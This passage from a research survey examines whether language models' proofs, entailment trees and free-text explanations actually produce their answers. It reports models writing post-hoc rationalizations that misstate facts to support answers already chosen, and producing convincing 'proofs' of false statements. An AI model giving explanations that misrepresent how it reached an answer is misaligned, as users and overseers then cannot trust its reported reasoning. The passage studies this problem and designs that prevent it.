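The ability to write proofs also appears to vary widely among models with similar answer scores. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write proofs that a program can check. On one task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems graded only on final answers, the same three models scored between 87.6% and 91.5%. The two tests use different problems, so the comparison is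 loose.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found a problem in modern models similar to All-At-Once's failure to verify its own proofs. The models often wrote proofs containing faulty inferences that they rejected when asked about them in isolation. So a model can write a step that it is able to identify as faulty, which makes the written step an unreliable guide to what the model would conclude.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch under more controlled conditions. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on synthetic word problems with valid worked solutions, using a format that a program can check step by step. On problems with 15 operations, the most seen in training, 0.5% of right answers came with an invalid solution. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did. Just over half of those invalid solutions contained no error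 of form or arithmetic. Their faults could be detected only by comparing the solution with the problem, and were usually a step that used the wrong quantity. The pattern resembles All-At-Once's, although these models write the solution before the answer.

### Other explanations for the mismatch

Exact-match scoring might explain some of the gap. It does not penalize a model for finding a different valid proof, because ProofWriter's data include every possible proof of each provable statement, and a match with any of them counts. But it does penalize a proof that contains unnecessary material. At depth 5, about 35% of PRover's wrong sets of connections included all the right ones plus some extra. Accepting all of these would raise its proof accuracy from 65% to about 77%, still 22 points below its answer accuracy. PRover's test also includes statements that cannot be proved, for which the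 gold "proof" is a particular failed attempt at one, and a mismatch there may mean little. This problem does not affect All-At-Once's 58.6%, because the depth-5 figures behind it cover only provable statements. Exact matching also does not explain the wrong proofs that Kazemi and colleagues found by hand.

A more serious difficulty is that writing a proof is harder than giving an answer. A true-or-false label can be right by luck, while a depth-5 proof in PRover's test has about seven connections that must all be right. A system that got each connection right 94% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect proof only 65% of the time. PRover got six of the seven right on average. A low proof score may therefore reflect small errors in writing down a derivation that the network largely carried out. The answer would then be better founded than the proof suggests, but it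 would still not have come from the written proof.

When a model writes the proof first, its answer may depend on the proof even if the proof is wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise distinguishes validity from faithfulness. An invalid proof can still lead to the right answer. In a problem from Puduppully and colleagues, a salt marsh has 21 manatees and a manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands is invalid, but its sum is correct, and the model may well have used that solution to reach its answer.

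The same applies to GPT-5.5's wrong explanations. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that when the model got a provable query wrong, its reasoning started correctly but then claimed that an available fact was missing. If it makes this mistake on an unprovable query, it reaches the right answer for a wrong reason. The researchers call such reasoning unfaithful to the derivation of the query, but it may be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

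Two further experiments by Puduppully and colleagues show why the rate of mismatch cannot settle whether a model relies on its written solution. In the first, they trained a model on solutions that belonged to other problems. It learned to write irrelevant solutions but still correctly answered 81.7% of problems within the trained range, mostly the short ones. A model without written solutions scored 87.6%, so the irrelevant text evidently contributed nothing. In the second, they scrambled the opening sentences of each training solution and left the rest readable. With the lightest scrambling, the model correctly answered 98.5% of the 15-operation problems, against 24.7% for the model without written solutions. Neither the model trained on irrelevant solutions nor the one trained on scrambled solutions ever produced a valid solution, but the latter depended heavily on what it wrote.

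## Trees built for an answer given in advance

On the synthetic rule tasks, the models had to find the answer themselves. In EntailmentBank, the collection of science trees, the researchers supply it. Dalvi and colleagues defined three tasks, and in each one the model receives the question, the correct answer and the hypothesis that combines them. The tasks differ only in the accompanying sentences:

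| Task | Sentences supplied | Trees that fully match the reference tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leaves of the reference tree | 35.3% |
| 2 | Those leaves and 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences | 25.6% |
| 3 | A large corpus, from which a retrieval program picks 25 sentences | 2.9% |

The model has to output a tree that ends at the given hypothesis. The tree cannot be a record of how the model chose the answer, because the model did not choose it. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the dataset as designed for "post-hoc tree reconstruction" in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, and they had to add the wrong options back before using it to test question answering.

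Supplying the answer in advance is consistent with Dalvi and colleagues' aim of showing how an answer follows from evidence. A reader can learn from a valid tree why astronauts carry oxygen, regardless of who picked the answer. They also hoped that trees would help people understand and debug a system's reasoning. Their tasks do not test this, because a system that is given the answer may not have reasoned its way to it.

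### What EntailmentWriter does with the hypothesis

The scores above are for EntailmentWriter, an 11-billion-parameter model that Dalvi and colleagues trained on these trees. Like All-At-Once, it writes the whole tree in one pass. The scores somewhat understate its performance because some valid trees differ from the reference. When people judged 50 trees from the first task, they accepted 58%.

EntailmentWriter ends the tree with the label "hypot" instead of having to write out the root, so it can finish a tree for any hypothesis, whether or not the earlier steps lead to it.

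Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees and found that 30% were correct and another 13% were nearly correct. Among the faulty steps, 47% had a conclusion that did not follow from the cited sentences, because the model had used information from elsewhere in its input. Another 41% only repeated a premise. In one tree, about compression waves, the model wrote the hypothesis as an intermediate conclusion and then presented it again as the conclusion of the last step.

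Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) give an example of each fault in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*. In the first, the hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. From the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days, EntailmentWriter concluded that the next new moon would occur 28 days after June 2. Neither premise mentions June. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model took the month from the hypothesis, but the date may have come from the question or the other supplied sentences, which the model also reads. In the second example, the model had to combine the premises that planting trees increases the number of trees and that tree roots reduce soil erosion. It restated the first premise and ignored the second.

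Some errors don't support the given answer. When the answer was that a person cannot see someone in a dark room, one of EntailmentWriter's intermediate conclusions was that the person outside can see the person in the dark room. A model that was only working backwards from the answer would be unlikely to write this. Some of its bad steps are just failures to combine sentences.

### Trees for false statements

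One way to find out how much a tree says about its answer is to ask for trees for wrong answers too. If they come as readily and look as good, the existence of a tree is little reason to believe the answer. In terms of probability, obtaining a tree multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by this ratio:

P(tree | hypothesis true) / P(tree | hypothesis false)

If a generator completes a tree for every hypothesis, a completed tree doesn't change the odds that the answer is correct. EntailmentBank alone is not enough to estimate how often a generator completes trees for wrong answers, because its annotators wrote trees only for correct ones.

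In *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022) paired each set of premises with both its true goal (their word for the hypothesis) and a false goal taken from another example. They chose false goals that shared many words with the example, so that they would be hard to spot, and checked by hand that the premises did not imply them.

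They first tested an end-to-end model, a smaller copy of EntailmentWriter that receives the goal and writes the whole tree. They measured its confidence in a tree by the average log-probability of the tokens, and used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well this confidence separated true goals from false ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true goal scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.57 with only the relevant premises and 0.62 with distractors added. It was almost as confident in its trees for false goals as in those for true ones.

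The paper's own system, SCSearch, splits the work between three models. The first receives two sentences and writes a conclusion without access to the goal. The second, which receives the goal, chooses which pair of sentences to combine next. The third checks whether any conclusion entails the goal. If none does within 20 steps, the search ends without a proof, an outcome the end-to-end model does not allow.

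| System | AUROC, relevant premises only | AUROC, with distractors | True goals reached, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, confidence in the tree | 0.57 | 0.62 | – |
| SCSearch | 0.91 | 0.85 | 52.9% |
| End-to-end, trained to label the goal first | 0.97 | 0.95 | 100% (by its own label) |

SCSearch missed nearly half of the true goals because Bostrom and colleagues set a strict threshold for the final judgment. They report that a slightly lower threshold would give about 80% recall at 80% precision. Since half of the goals were false, SCSearch would then reach roughly 80% of the true goals and 20% of the false ones. Finding a tree would multiply the odds that the goal is true by about four, which is useful evidence but far from proof. The comparison with the end-to-end model's confidence is also uneven, because SCSearch's third component was trained specifically to recognize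 entailment.

The last row of the table is for a version trained on both true and false goals to print "T" or "F" before its tree. It distinguished true goals from false ones better than SCSearch did, but by its label rather than its tree. Bostrom and colleagues call its trees post-hoc explanations of the T-or-F decision, and note that it can print "T" and then a nonsensical tree.

Three annotators also judged individual steps from trees for true goals. They accepted 82.3% of SCSearch's steps and 65.0% of the end-to-end model's. Hiding the goal explains at most part of the difference, because SCSearch's step model also trained on about 120,000 extra examples from Wikipedia. Without them, 74.0% of its steps were valid. The remaining nine-point advantage is modest given samples of 100 steps per system.

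Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of test can be too easy. In one dataset they describe, the false hypotheses are drawn at random and share so few words with the premises that a simple classifier identifies almost all of them. EntailmentWriter's confidence still scored only 0.53 and 0.65 on this dataset, so the model's trees did not reflect even an obvious mismatch between premises and hypothesis.

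Yang and colleagues obtained a clearer result on RuleTaker. They trained tree generators only on provable statements. At test time, each generator wrote one proof for a statement and another for its negation, and a classifier used the two proof scores to decide whether the statement was proved, disproved or neither. This method gave the right answer in 54.8% of cases with a one-pass generator and 64.3% with a stepwise one. They then added a verifier, a separate model that scores each step from its premises and conclusion alone, and searched for the proof with the best score. Accuracy rose to 99.3%. The generators' training data contained no invalid steps, and without a verifier the generators often scored proofs of false statements too highly.

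### Right answers with flawed trees

Conversely, a good answer can come with a bad tree. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, describe this problem as common. They studied decompositions, in which a model is given a hypothesis and proposes two or three premises that would together establish it. Each decomposition is one step of a tree, written from the conclusion down.

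One correct hypothesis was that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The model proposed that becoming wider is a change in the canyon's landscape, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three premises are true, but the annotators gave the decomposition 2 out of 5 because nothing in it connects erosion with the widening. Deposition, one of the wrong options, also changes landscapes, so a model could defend that answer by replacing a single word.

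Weir and colleagues rated about 1,000 decompositions by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, some for science questions and some for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Only 27% received a 4 or 5, their threshold for sufficient support. At least one premise was irrelevant in 49% of the decompositions and redundant in 36%. The sample includes decompositions of wrong answers as well as right ones, so 27% is not the success rate for right answers. The ratings were also of raw proposals, before the filtering that a full system would apply.

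No decomposition of a wrong science answer passed. The annotators had checked those premises for truth, and true premises cannot properly establish a false conclusion. They did not check the facts on HotpotQA, and some decompositions of wrong answers passed there. A model can therefore give a wrong answer a logically adequate step if it is free to invent the premises. Dalvi and colleagues trained one version of EntailmentWriter to write its own leaf premises, given only a question and an answer. They report that about 35% of its trees in a manual sample were valid and informative, but warn that such models can produce false facts.

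Hong and colleagues compared answer accuracy with tree quality more directly. They gave GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT science questions without the answers and had people check the trees for 50 of them. GPT-3 answered 86% correctly and ChatGPT 92%, but only 4% of GPT-3's trees and 14% of ChatGPT's had true leaves, only valid steps and a conclusion that supported the chosen answer. If the accuracy figures describe the same 50 questions, ChatGPT gave a right answer without a fully sound tree on at least 78% of them. The standard was strict, since a step that merely repeated a premise counted as invalid, but the result shows that models also produce flawed trees when they don't receive the answer in advance.

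### Newer models and assigned conclusions

The models in these experiments are old, and the closest evidence on newer ones comes from mathematics. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether ten models would "prove" false statements. The best model, GPT-5, did so in 29.0% of cases. Unlike EntailmentWriter, it usually did not supply a proof, but it supplied one often enough that a proof alone was weak evidence that a statement was true. Models that were better at solving problems tended to produce fewer false proofs (a correlation of −0.62), but DeepSeek-V3.1 had the third-best problem-solving score and a very high rate of false proofs.

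Other recent work tells the model which conclusion to support. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows a model an explanation for one option of a multiple-choice question and asks it to rewrite the text in the same style to support another option. It then asks for an answer based on the rewritten text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives the model a predicted answer and asks it to explain why that answer is correct, much like EntailmentBank's tasks. An alternative prompt asks for reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not. Unlike a request for a tree ending at a fixed hypothesis, this prompt allows the model to object.

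### Can a proof that starts from its goal be sound?

Logicians and programmers often start from the statement they want to prove and look for rules that would establish it. To prove that Charlie is quiet, a program can start from the rule that big and young people are quiet and work back to stated facts. The proof is valid even though the program started from the conclusion. The same search fails for Dave because no fact or rule establishes that Dave is big. Backward search is sound because the program accepts only steps that the rules allow, regardless of why it tried them.

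Experiments on entailment trees show that a system can see the answer and still produce much better steps, provided that something independent of the answer checks them. SCSearch needs the goal to choose its steps. When the premises included distractors, one version reached 47.4% of the true goals if its search model received the goal and 7.9% if it did not. Yang and colleagues go further and let their generator read the hypothesis while writing conclusions. In their manual check, 43% of EntailmentWriter's steps were valid, against 65% for their stepwise generator and 77% once the verifier guided its search.

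When the steps are written in ordinary language, however, the model that checks them can make mistakes. The most precise classifier that Weir and colleagues tested on science questions had a precision of 68%, so about a third of the decompositions it accepted did not meet their standard. The longer a system searches for a proof of a false hypothesis, the more chances such a classifier has to accept a bad step.

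Even a perfect check would show only that the answer follows from the facts, not how a model would have chosen it. The tree can affect the choice only if the system also builds trees for the competing answers and chooses among them by the quality of their trees, as Entailer does.

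## The case for writing the explanation before the answer

An explanation can influence a model's answer only if the model writes the explanation first. Researchers call this order explain-then-predict, and the reverse predict-then-explain. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, describe explain-then-predict as the more natural way to solve an inference problem, since it means thinking of an explanation and then using it to decide. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, call an explanation "reasoning" if the model writes it without seeing an answer and "rationalization" if the model already has one. They hold that rationalizations can't count as commonsense reasoning but may still make a model easier to interpret.

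Most experiments comparing the two orders use free-text explanations of a sentence or two instead of trees, but the same argument applies to both.

### What each order permits

The two orders correspond to the two factorizations given earlier for trees, with E for an explanation of any kind in place of the tree T:

Explain-then-predict: P(E, A | Q) = P(E | Q) × P(A | E, Q)

Predict-then-explain: P(A, E | Q) = P(A | Q) × P(E | A, Q)

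In predict-then-explain, the model computes P(A | Q) before any explanation exists, so replacing the explanation would not change the answer. In explain-then-predict, the model computes P(A | E, Q) using the explanation it has already written, and a different explanation may lead to a different answer. But if P(A | E, Q) is the same for every possible explanation, it equals P(A | Q), and the explanation has no effect even though it came first. For example, a model might give "Charlie is quiet" a 90% chance of being true whatever tree it has just written.

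The claim about predict-then-explain depends on the decoding method. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, state it for greedy decoding, which fixes each token before generating the next. Beam search keeps several partial outputs and returns the one with the highest total probability. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.55 and "False" 0.45, but the best explanation has a probability of 0.1 after "True" and 0.2 after "False". The totals are 0.055 and 0.09, so beam search would return "False" because of an explanation that comes after it.

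Explanations in training data or in a prompt's examples can also affect the answer, whether the model writes its own explanation before or after it. But these are different explanations from the one printed with the answer.

### Early comparisons

SNLI is a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Camburu and colleagues extended SNLI by paying people to explain the correct labels. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The explanation for "contradiction" is that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

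Their predict-then-explain model chose a label and then generated an explanation from the sentence pair and that label. For explain-then-predict, they trained one network to write an explanation and another to choose a label from the explanation alone. They then scored explanations for 100 test pairs by hand:

| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
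| Explain-then-predict, basic | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Camburu and colleagues conclude that a model that writes its explanation before predicting a label loses some accuracy, but that we can be more confident its correct labels rest on the right reasons.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The researchers trained the explain-then-predict generator only to produce explanations and kept the version that best predicted the wording of human explanations. They trained the other model on labels and explanations together and kept the version with the most accurate labels. These differences in training and selection alone could account for much of the difference in explanation quality. The scores also measure whether an explanation is correct, not whether it determined the label.

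Rajani and colleagues worked with CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They trained the language model GPT to write an explanation from the question and the options, and gave its explanations to a second model, BERT, along with the question. On development questions with three options, accuracy rose from 63.8% without explanations to 72.6% with them. On the test set of a later version with five options, it fell from 56.7% without explanations to 55.7% with them.

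Some evidence suggests that BERT relied on the explanations. When the researchers rewrote 50 of them to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% baseline without explanations. But in other cases, BERT ignored a helpful explanation. One question asked where to store spare linens near one's socks. The generated explanation was that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, but BERT did not choose "dresser drawers".

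Rajani and colleagues also gave GPT the answer and had it write rationalizations. These were often identical to the explanations it wrote without the answer, or differed only in word order or in which option they named. People who saw only the generated text picked the intended answer 42% of the time for both kinds. A reader could not have told from such texts whether the answer or the explanation came first.

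### What an answerer loses without the question

In Rajani and colleagues' system, BERT could still answer from the question and disregard the explanation. Camburu and colleagues' pipeline prevents this by hiding the question from the answerer, which changes the formula to:

P(E, A | Q) = P(E | Q) × P(A | E)

The answerer gets all its information about the question from the explanation. Researchers therefore call such pipelines faithful by construction, meaning that the system computes its answer only from the text it displays.

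Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, measured the cost. They compared a pipeline with a joint model, a single network that writes the answer and then an explanation. Both used the 220-million-parameter version of T5, and the pipeline used two copies. They also gave answerers human explanations, with and without the question:

| Questions | Joint model | Pipeline | Human explanation only | Human explanation and question |
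|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.8% | 89.1% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CommonsenseQA, three options | 64.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, five options | 55.6% | 45.5% | 68.6% | 80.8% |

Part of the loss comes from missing information. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. This is enough for someone who knows the question, but the answerer receives only the explanation and the options, so it has to infer the question. Even with human explanations, hiding the question lowered the score by 12 points on the five-option questions. The drop was only one point on e-SNLI, whose annotators had instructions to write self-contained explanations.

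Poor explanations account for the rest, and probably for most of the loss on CommonsenseQA. On the three-option questions, the same answerer scored 84.8% with human explanations, 53.5% with the pipeline's, and 62.0% with those from the joint model, which had already chosen an answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues take this as evidence that a model writes better explanations when it has also learned to predict the answer. People could also see the correct answer while writing their explanations, so no system can be expected to match the scores obtained with human explanations.

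The joint model was also less accurate on the three-option questions, scoring about four points below a T5 model that gave only answers, which scored 69.2%.

### Answers carried by the wording

A pipeline forces the answer to depend on the explanation, but the answer may depend little on the reasons given. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue that Camburu and colleagues' pipeline resembles post-hoc explanation. To explain the correct label, the first network has to predict it. Its word choice can then reveal the label, so the second network only needs to identify the label from the style.

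People phrase explanations differently for different labels. A neutral explanation typically says that "just because" one thing is true "doesn't mean" another is, whereas an explanation for entailment often says that one thing "implies" another. Camburu and colleagues had people rewrite the most formulaic explanations, about 11% of the total, but a classifier that saw only the human explanations still identified the label 96.83% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show whether the classifier used style or content, since a good explanation of a contradiction will normally make clear that there is one.

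Kumar and Talukdar built a system that writes three explanations for each sentence pair, one in support of each label. A second component then reads the pair and the explanations and selects a label. The researchers replaced every explanation with a random one that supported the same label for a different pair, so an explanation about a woman in a park might accompany two sentences about firefighters. In one version of the system, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. The second component had apparently used each explanation to identify the label it was scoring, and judged the sentence pair directly.

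Kumar and Talukdar then trained the component to prefer the matching explanation over random ones for the same label. The same replacement reduced this version's accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to the one in three expected from guessing. So a system can learn to depend on an explanation's content, but they warn that it could still learn other shortcuts. Their test doesn't show that Camburu and colleagues' pipeline relied on style, because that pipeline's answerer wasn't given the sentence pair.

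In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call it label leakage when an observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Using a T5 model as the observer, they estimated that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on e-SNLI. They don't regard leakage as a fault, but it complicates tests of how well explanations help an observer predict a model's output, because an explanation that merely repeats the answer would get a perfect score.

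Their metric therefore separates the explanations that leak from those that don't. In each group, it measures how much the explanation improves the observer's accuracy over seeing the question alone, and then it averages the two gains:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

"Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability" compares a system that writes one explanation without seeing an answer with one that writes a separate explanation for each possible answer. In both, a second model reads the question and the explanations, then chooses an answer. On the metric the paper is named for, the answer-specific explanations scored 10.3 on CommonsenseQA and 6.7 on SNLI, while the explanations written without an answer scored 3.8 and 0.6. The two systems did not differ significantly in accuracy.

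The metric behind this result gives an advantage to a writer who knows which answer to support. Like other simulatability scores, it doesn't measure whether the explanation helped to produce the output, so the result doesn't clearly favour rationalization. The better-scoring system also wrote its explanations for given answers before making its final choice. An explanation can therefore rationalize one candidate answer and also be part of the evidence the system uses to choose between candidates.

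### Explanations linked to answers that came first

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the joint model's answers and explanations were at least connected. If the network produced them by unrelated mechanisms, the explanation could not be faithful.

The first test, called robustness equivalence, added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the answer broke down while the explanation stayed good, or the reverse, the two would have to be largely separate. On the three-option CommonsenseQA questions, both stayed good under noise with a variance of up to 15 and broke down at 20.

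The other test, feature importance agreement, starts by finding the input words that most affect the answer, using the gradient (how much the answer's score changes when a word's representation changes slightly). When the researchers masked those words and retrained the model, its explanations worsened more than they did when random words were masked. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation also reduced answer accuracy more than random masking did. The joint model passed both tests on e-SNLI and both versions of CommonsenseQA.

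The noise test is weak evidence on its own because the network often failed completely at high noise levels. On the hamburger question, for example, it just repeated "indigestion". The masking test is more specific, but neither test shows that the explanation influenced the answer, which would be impossible because the joint model prints the answer first and decodes greedily. The connection between the answer and the explanation must come from the explanation's dependence on the printed answer, from the shared network, or from both. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore describe the tests as a necessary check, not proof of faithfulness.

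### Both orders with the same model

Ye and Durrett compared the orders more directly. They prompted language models with worked examples in which the explanation came either before or after the answer, and did no further training. They used three kinds of questions: synthetic ones about people's jobs and acquaintances, HotpotQA questions with misleading paragraphs added, and e-SNLI. The table gives average accuracy for two OpenAI models:

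| Model | Prompt | Synthetic | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No explanations | 54.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| | Explanation first | 58.5% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| | Answer first | 53.6% | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | No explanations | 72.0% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| | Explanation first | 86.9% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| | Answer first | 81.1% | 77.2% | 69.4% |

With the stronger model, text-davinci-002, putting the explanation first worked better on all three datasets, although the results on e-SNLI varied widely between sets of examples. Two other models, OPT and GPT-3, did better with the explanation first on HotpotQA and worse on the other two. The 18-point gap for InstructGPT on e-SNLI suggests that writing an explanation first can change many answers for the worse. Part of the gap could come from the layout of the examples in the prompt, which changed along with the order.

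Ye and Durrett also checked whether the explanations were factual (consistent with the text supplied) and whether they entailed the answer. A program could judge both on the synthetic questions. When InstructGPT answered first, 95.2% of its explanations entailed its answer and 51.6% were factual. When it explained first, 64.8% entailed its answer and 72.8% were factual. The other three models showed the same pattern.

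The answer-first figures are consistent with rationalization. The model had to support the answer it had already given, and when that answer was wrong, it usually misstated the facts to do so. When the explanation came first, InstructGPT's answer did not follow from it in over a third of cases, which undermines the idea that a model will follow an explanation just because it wrote one. In a HotpotQA example, it correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older. On HotpotQA as a whole, however, explanations entailed the answer more often when they came first (91.2% against 82.0%), so the pattern depends on the task.

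A checker can make use of a rationalization that distorts the facts. In the answer-first setting, Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers to each synthetic question and took the first one whose explanation matched the text. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. The explanations affected which answer the system returned, even though each was written after its own answer and could not have influenced it.

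These models are several generations old, but the small models that Puduppully and colleagues trained more recently also differed widely in how much they relied on solutions written before the answer.

### The order inside a tree

A tree can come before the answer field and still state the answer first. Suppose that a model writes the root R, then the supporting steps S, and finally the answer A:

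P(R, S, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(S | R, Q) × P(A | R, S, Q)

If the root is "Charlie is quiet", the model only has to copy it to answer "True". The supporting steps come after the root, just as an explanation comes after the answer in predict-then-explain. They could still affect the answer if the model checked them and revised it, but the format doesn't require this. Gontier and colleagues' backward proofs had this structure, and often combined a right answer with invalid steps.

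Writing the leaves first removes this problem, because the root can then depend on the steps. But the first leaf may still reveal the answer. If a model has learned to write trees only for provable statements and "None" for the rest, starting a tree already implies that the answer will be "True". The answer field could then depend on whether there is a tree rather than on its steps, much as Kumar and Talukdar's system used explanations as tags. A safer format would require a derivation for false and undecided statements too, and would not reveal the verdict until the last step.

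Leakage also means something different for trees because the root of a valid tree is the hypothesis, so a complete tree always reveals the answer. To test whether the steps matter, a researcher would have to hide the root and vary the steps that lead to it.

Reasoning models, which write long reasoning before their final output, add another complication. If Z stands for that reasoning and T for a tree in the final output, the order is:

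P(Z, T, A | Q) = P(Z | Q) × P(T | Z, Q) × P(A | T, Z, Q)

Z may already contain the answer when the model starts the tree, and the model may then write the tree to fit that answer. To a user who sees only the final output, a leaves-first tree followed by an answer would still look like explain-then-predict. Even without reasoning in Z, the model's internal state may contain the answer before the model writes the first leaf. Researchers have to investigate this with probes because the order of the text can't reveal it.

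## The case for building systems whose answer must come from the tree

Camburu and colleagues hid the question from the network that picked the label, so it had to use the explanation. Other researchers have extended this kind of faithful-by-construction design to trees with many steps. They divide the work between components, limit what each can read, and compute the answer only from the displayed steps.

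The main advantage of computing the answer from the tree is that nobody has to run experiments to find out whether the steps matter. A user who doubts the answer can look for the step responsible, correct it and rerun the rest. With an ordinary model, correcting the tree might not change the answer. Systems that use the tree this way usually lose some accuracy, speed or flexibility, and their guarantee that the answer depends on the steps covers only part of the process.

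### Deriving everything before looking up the question

The iterative version of ProofWriter keeps the question away from the language model altogether. Tafjord and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. The model reads the theory and generates one conclusion that follows from a single rule, then the rule and facts that support it.
2. A program adds the conclusion to the theory and runs the model again.
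3. The cycle ends when the model outputs "None".
4. The program searches the conclusions for the statement in question and for its negation. If it finds the statement, the answer is true, and if it finds the negation, the answer is false. If it finds neither, the answer in the open-world variant is "unknown".

Given the Charlie theory, the model would derive that Charlie is kind, then young, then quiet, and the program would find "Charlie is quiet" in the list. The model never received this statement as input, so it can't have worked backwards from it.

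Tafjord and colleagues trained the model on theories up to depth 3 and tested it up to depth 5. In the open-world variant, it got 98.8% of the depth-5 answers and 86.4% of the proofs right. All-At-Once, after similar training, got far fewer proofs right. On 5,270 questions about hand-written rules on birds and electricity, the model got 97.0% of the answers and 97.0% of the proofs right.

The depth-5 scores qualify Tafjord and colleagues' claim that these proofs are faithful, because at least 12.4% of the questions had a right answer without a correct proof. In the open-world variant, the program can only answer such a question correctly if the model has derived the statement or its negation, so the model must have reached the right conclusion and made a mistake in supporting it. This probably happens because the model writes each conclusion before citing the premises, so it can state something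 true and then cite the wrong rule. A wrong citation doesn't change the answer, which depends on the list of conclusions.

The method is also slow, because the model derives everything it can regardless of the question. If the theory also included a rule that young people who are not kind are big, the model would derive under the closed-world assumption that Erin is big and then that she is quiet, even if the question was about Charlie. Each conclusion also lengthens the input, which is limited to 512 tokens by default.

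### Choosing the premises before the conclusion

Sanyal and colleagues object to the order within each step, as noted earlier. They reverse it in FaiRR, which has three neural components and a simple lookup program:

1. The rule selector reads the statement to be judged, the facts and the rules. It picks one rule or stops the process.
2. The fact selector reads the statement, the chosen rule and the facts, and picks the facts to combine with the rule.
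3. The composer reads only the chosen rule and facts, and writes a conclusion, which joins the list of facts.
4. Once the rule selector stops, the program looks for the statement or its negation among the conclusions.

The difference is clear from the probabilities. With C for the theory, H for the statement, S for the cited rule and facts, and I for the new conclusion, one step of each system is:

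Iterative ProofWriter: P(I, S | C) = P(I | C) × P(S | I, C)

FaiRR: P(S, I | C, H) = P(S | C, H) × P(I | S)

Only ProofWriter conditions its conclusion on the whole theory, and Sanyal and colleagues found cases where sentences it didn't cite apparently affected that conclusion. Given only the rule that blue people are quiet and the fact that Chris is blue, ProofWriter correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When they added that Steve is blue, it wrote "Dave is quiet" and cited the sentence about Chris. They chose theories on which ProofWriter had already made errors, so the examples show that irrelevant sentences can interfere, but not how often they do.

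FaiRR's restrictions slightly lowered its accuracy. On depth-3 questions, it answered 96.6% correctly, against 99.7% for the iterative ProofWriter. Across all depths up to 3, the scores were 99.2% and 99.8%. In a sample of 50 errors, 80% came from the rule selector stopping too soon. When the researchers replaced the names in the theories with unfamiliar ones, FaiRR answered 89.8% of depth-3 questions correctly, against 72.7% for ProofWriter. When they replaced the attributes instead, ProofWriter was about one point ahead overall.

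FaiRR also sometimes reaches a correct answer with an incorrect proof. At depth 3, its proof accuracy was 95.3%, slightly below its answer accuracy. An incorrect proof could result if the fact selector chose only "Charlie is big" to go with the rule that big and young people are quiet, and the composer still wrote "Charlie is quiet". The tree would be invalid, but it would show the shortcut that led to the answer. A symbolic program like the one that applied the rules in Enström and colleagues' system would not draw this conclusion without both facts.

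### Hiding the question from the inference step

Lookup works only for questions about whether a given statement is true. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) extended the approach to questions such as "What colour is Greg?" It uses one pretrained language model in two roles. In the selection role, the model reads the question and the context (the stock of facts and rules) and picks some sentences from the context. In the inference role, it reads only those sentences and writes a conclusion, which the system adds to the context. After a fixed number of rounds, the last conclusion is the answer.

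In one example, Greg and Brian are lions and Brian is white. The system selects the two facts about Brian and infers that lions are often white. It then combines this with the fact that Greg is a lion, and answers that Greg is white. The user can see that the answer depends on a weak generalization from a single lion. When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selections freely, it often made up facts, so they had it score the sentences in the context and took the most probable one.

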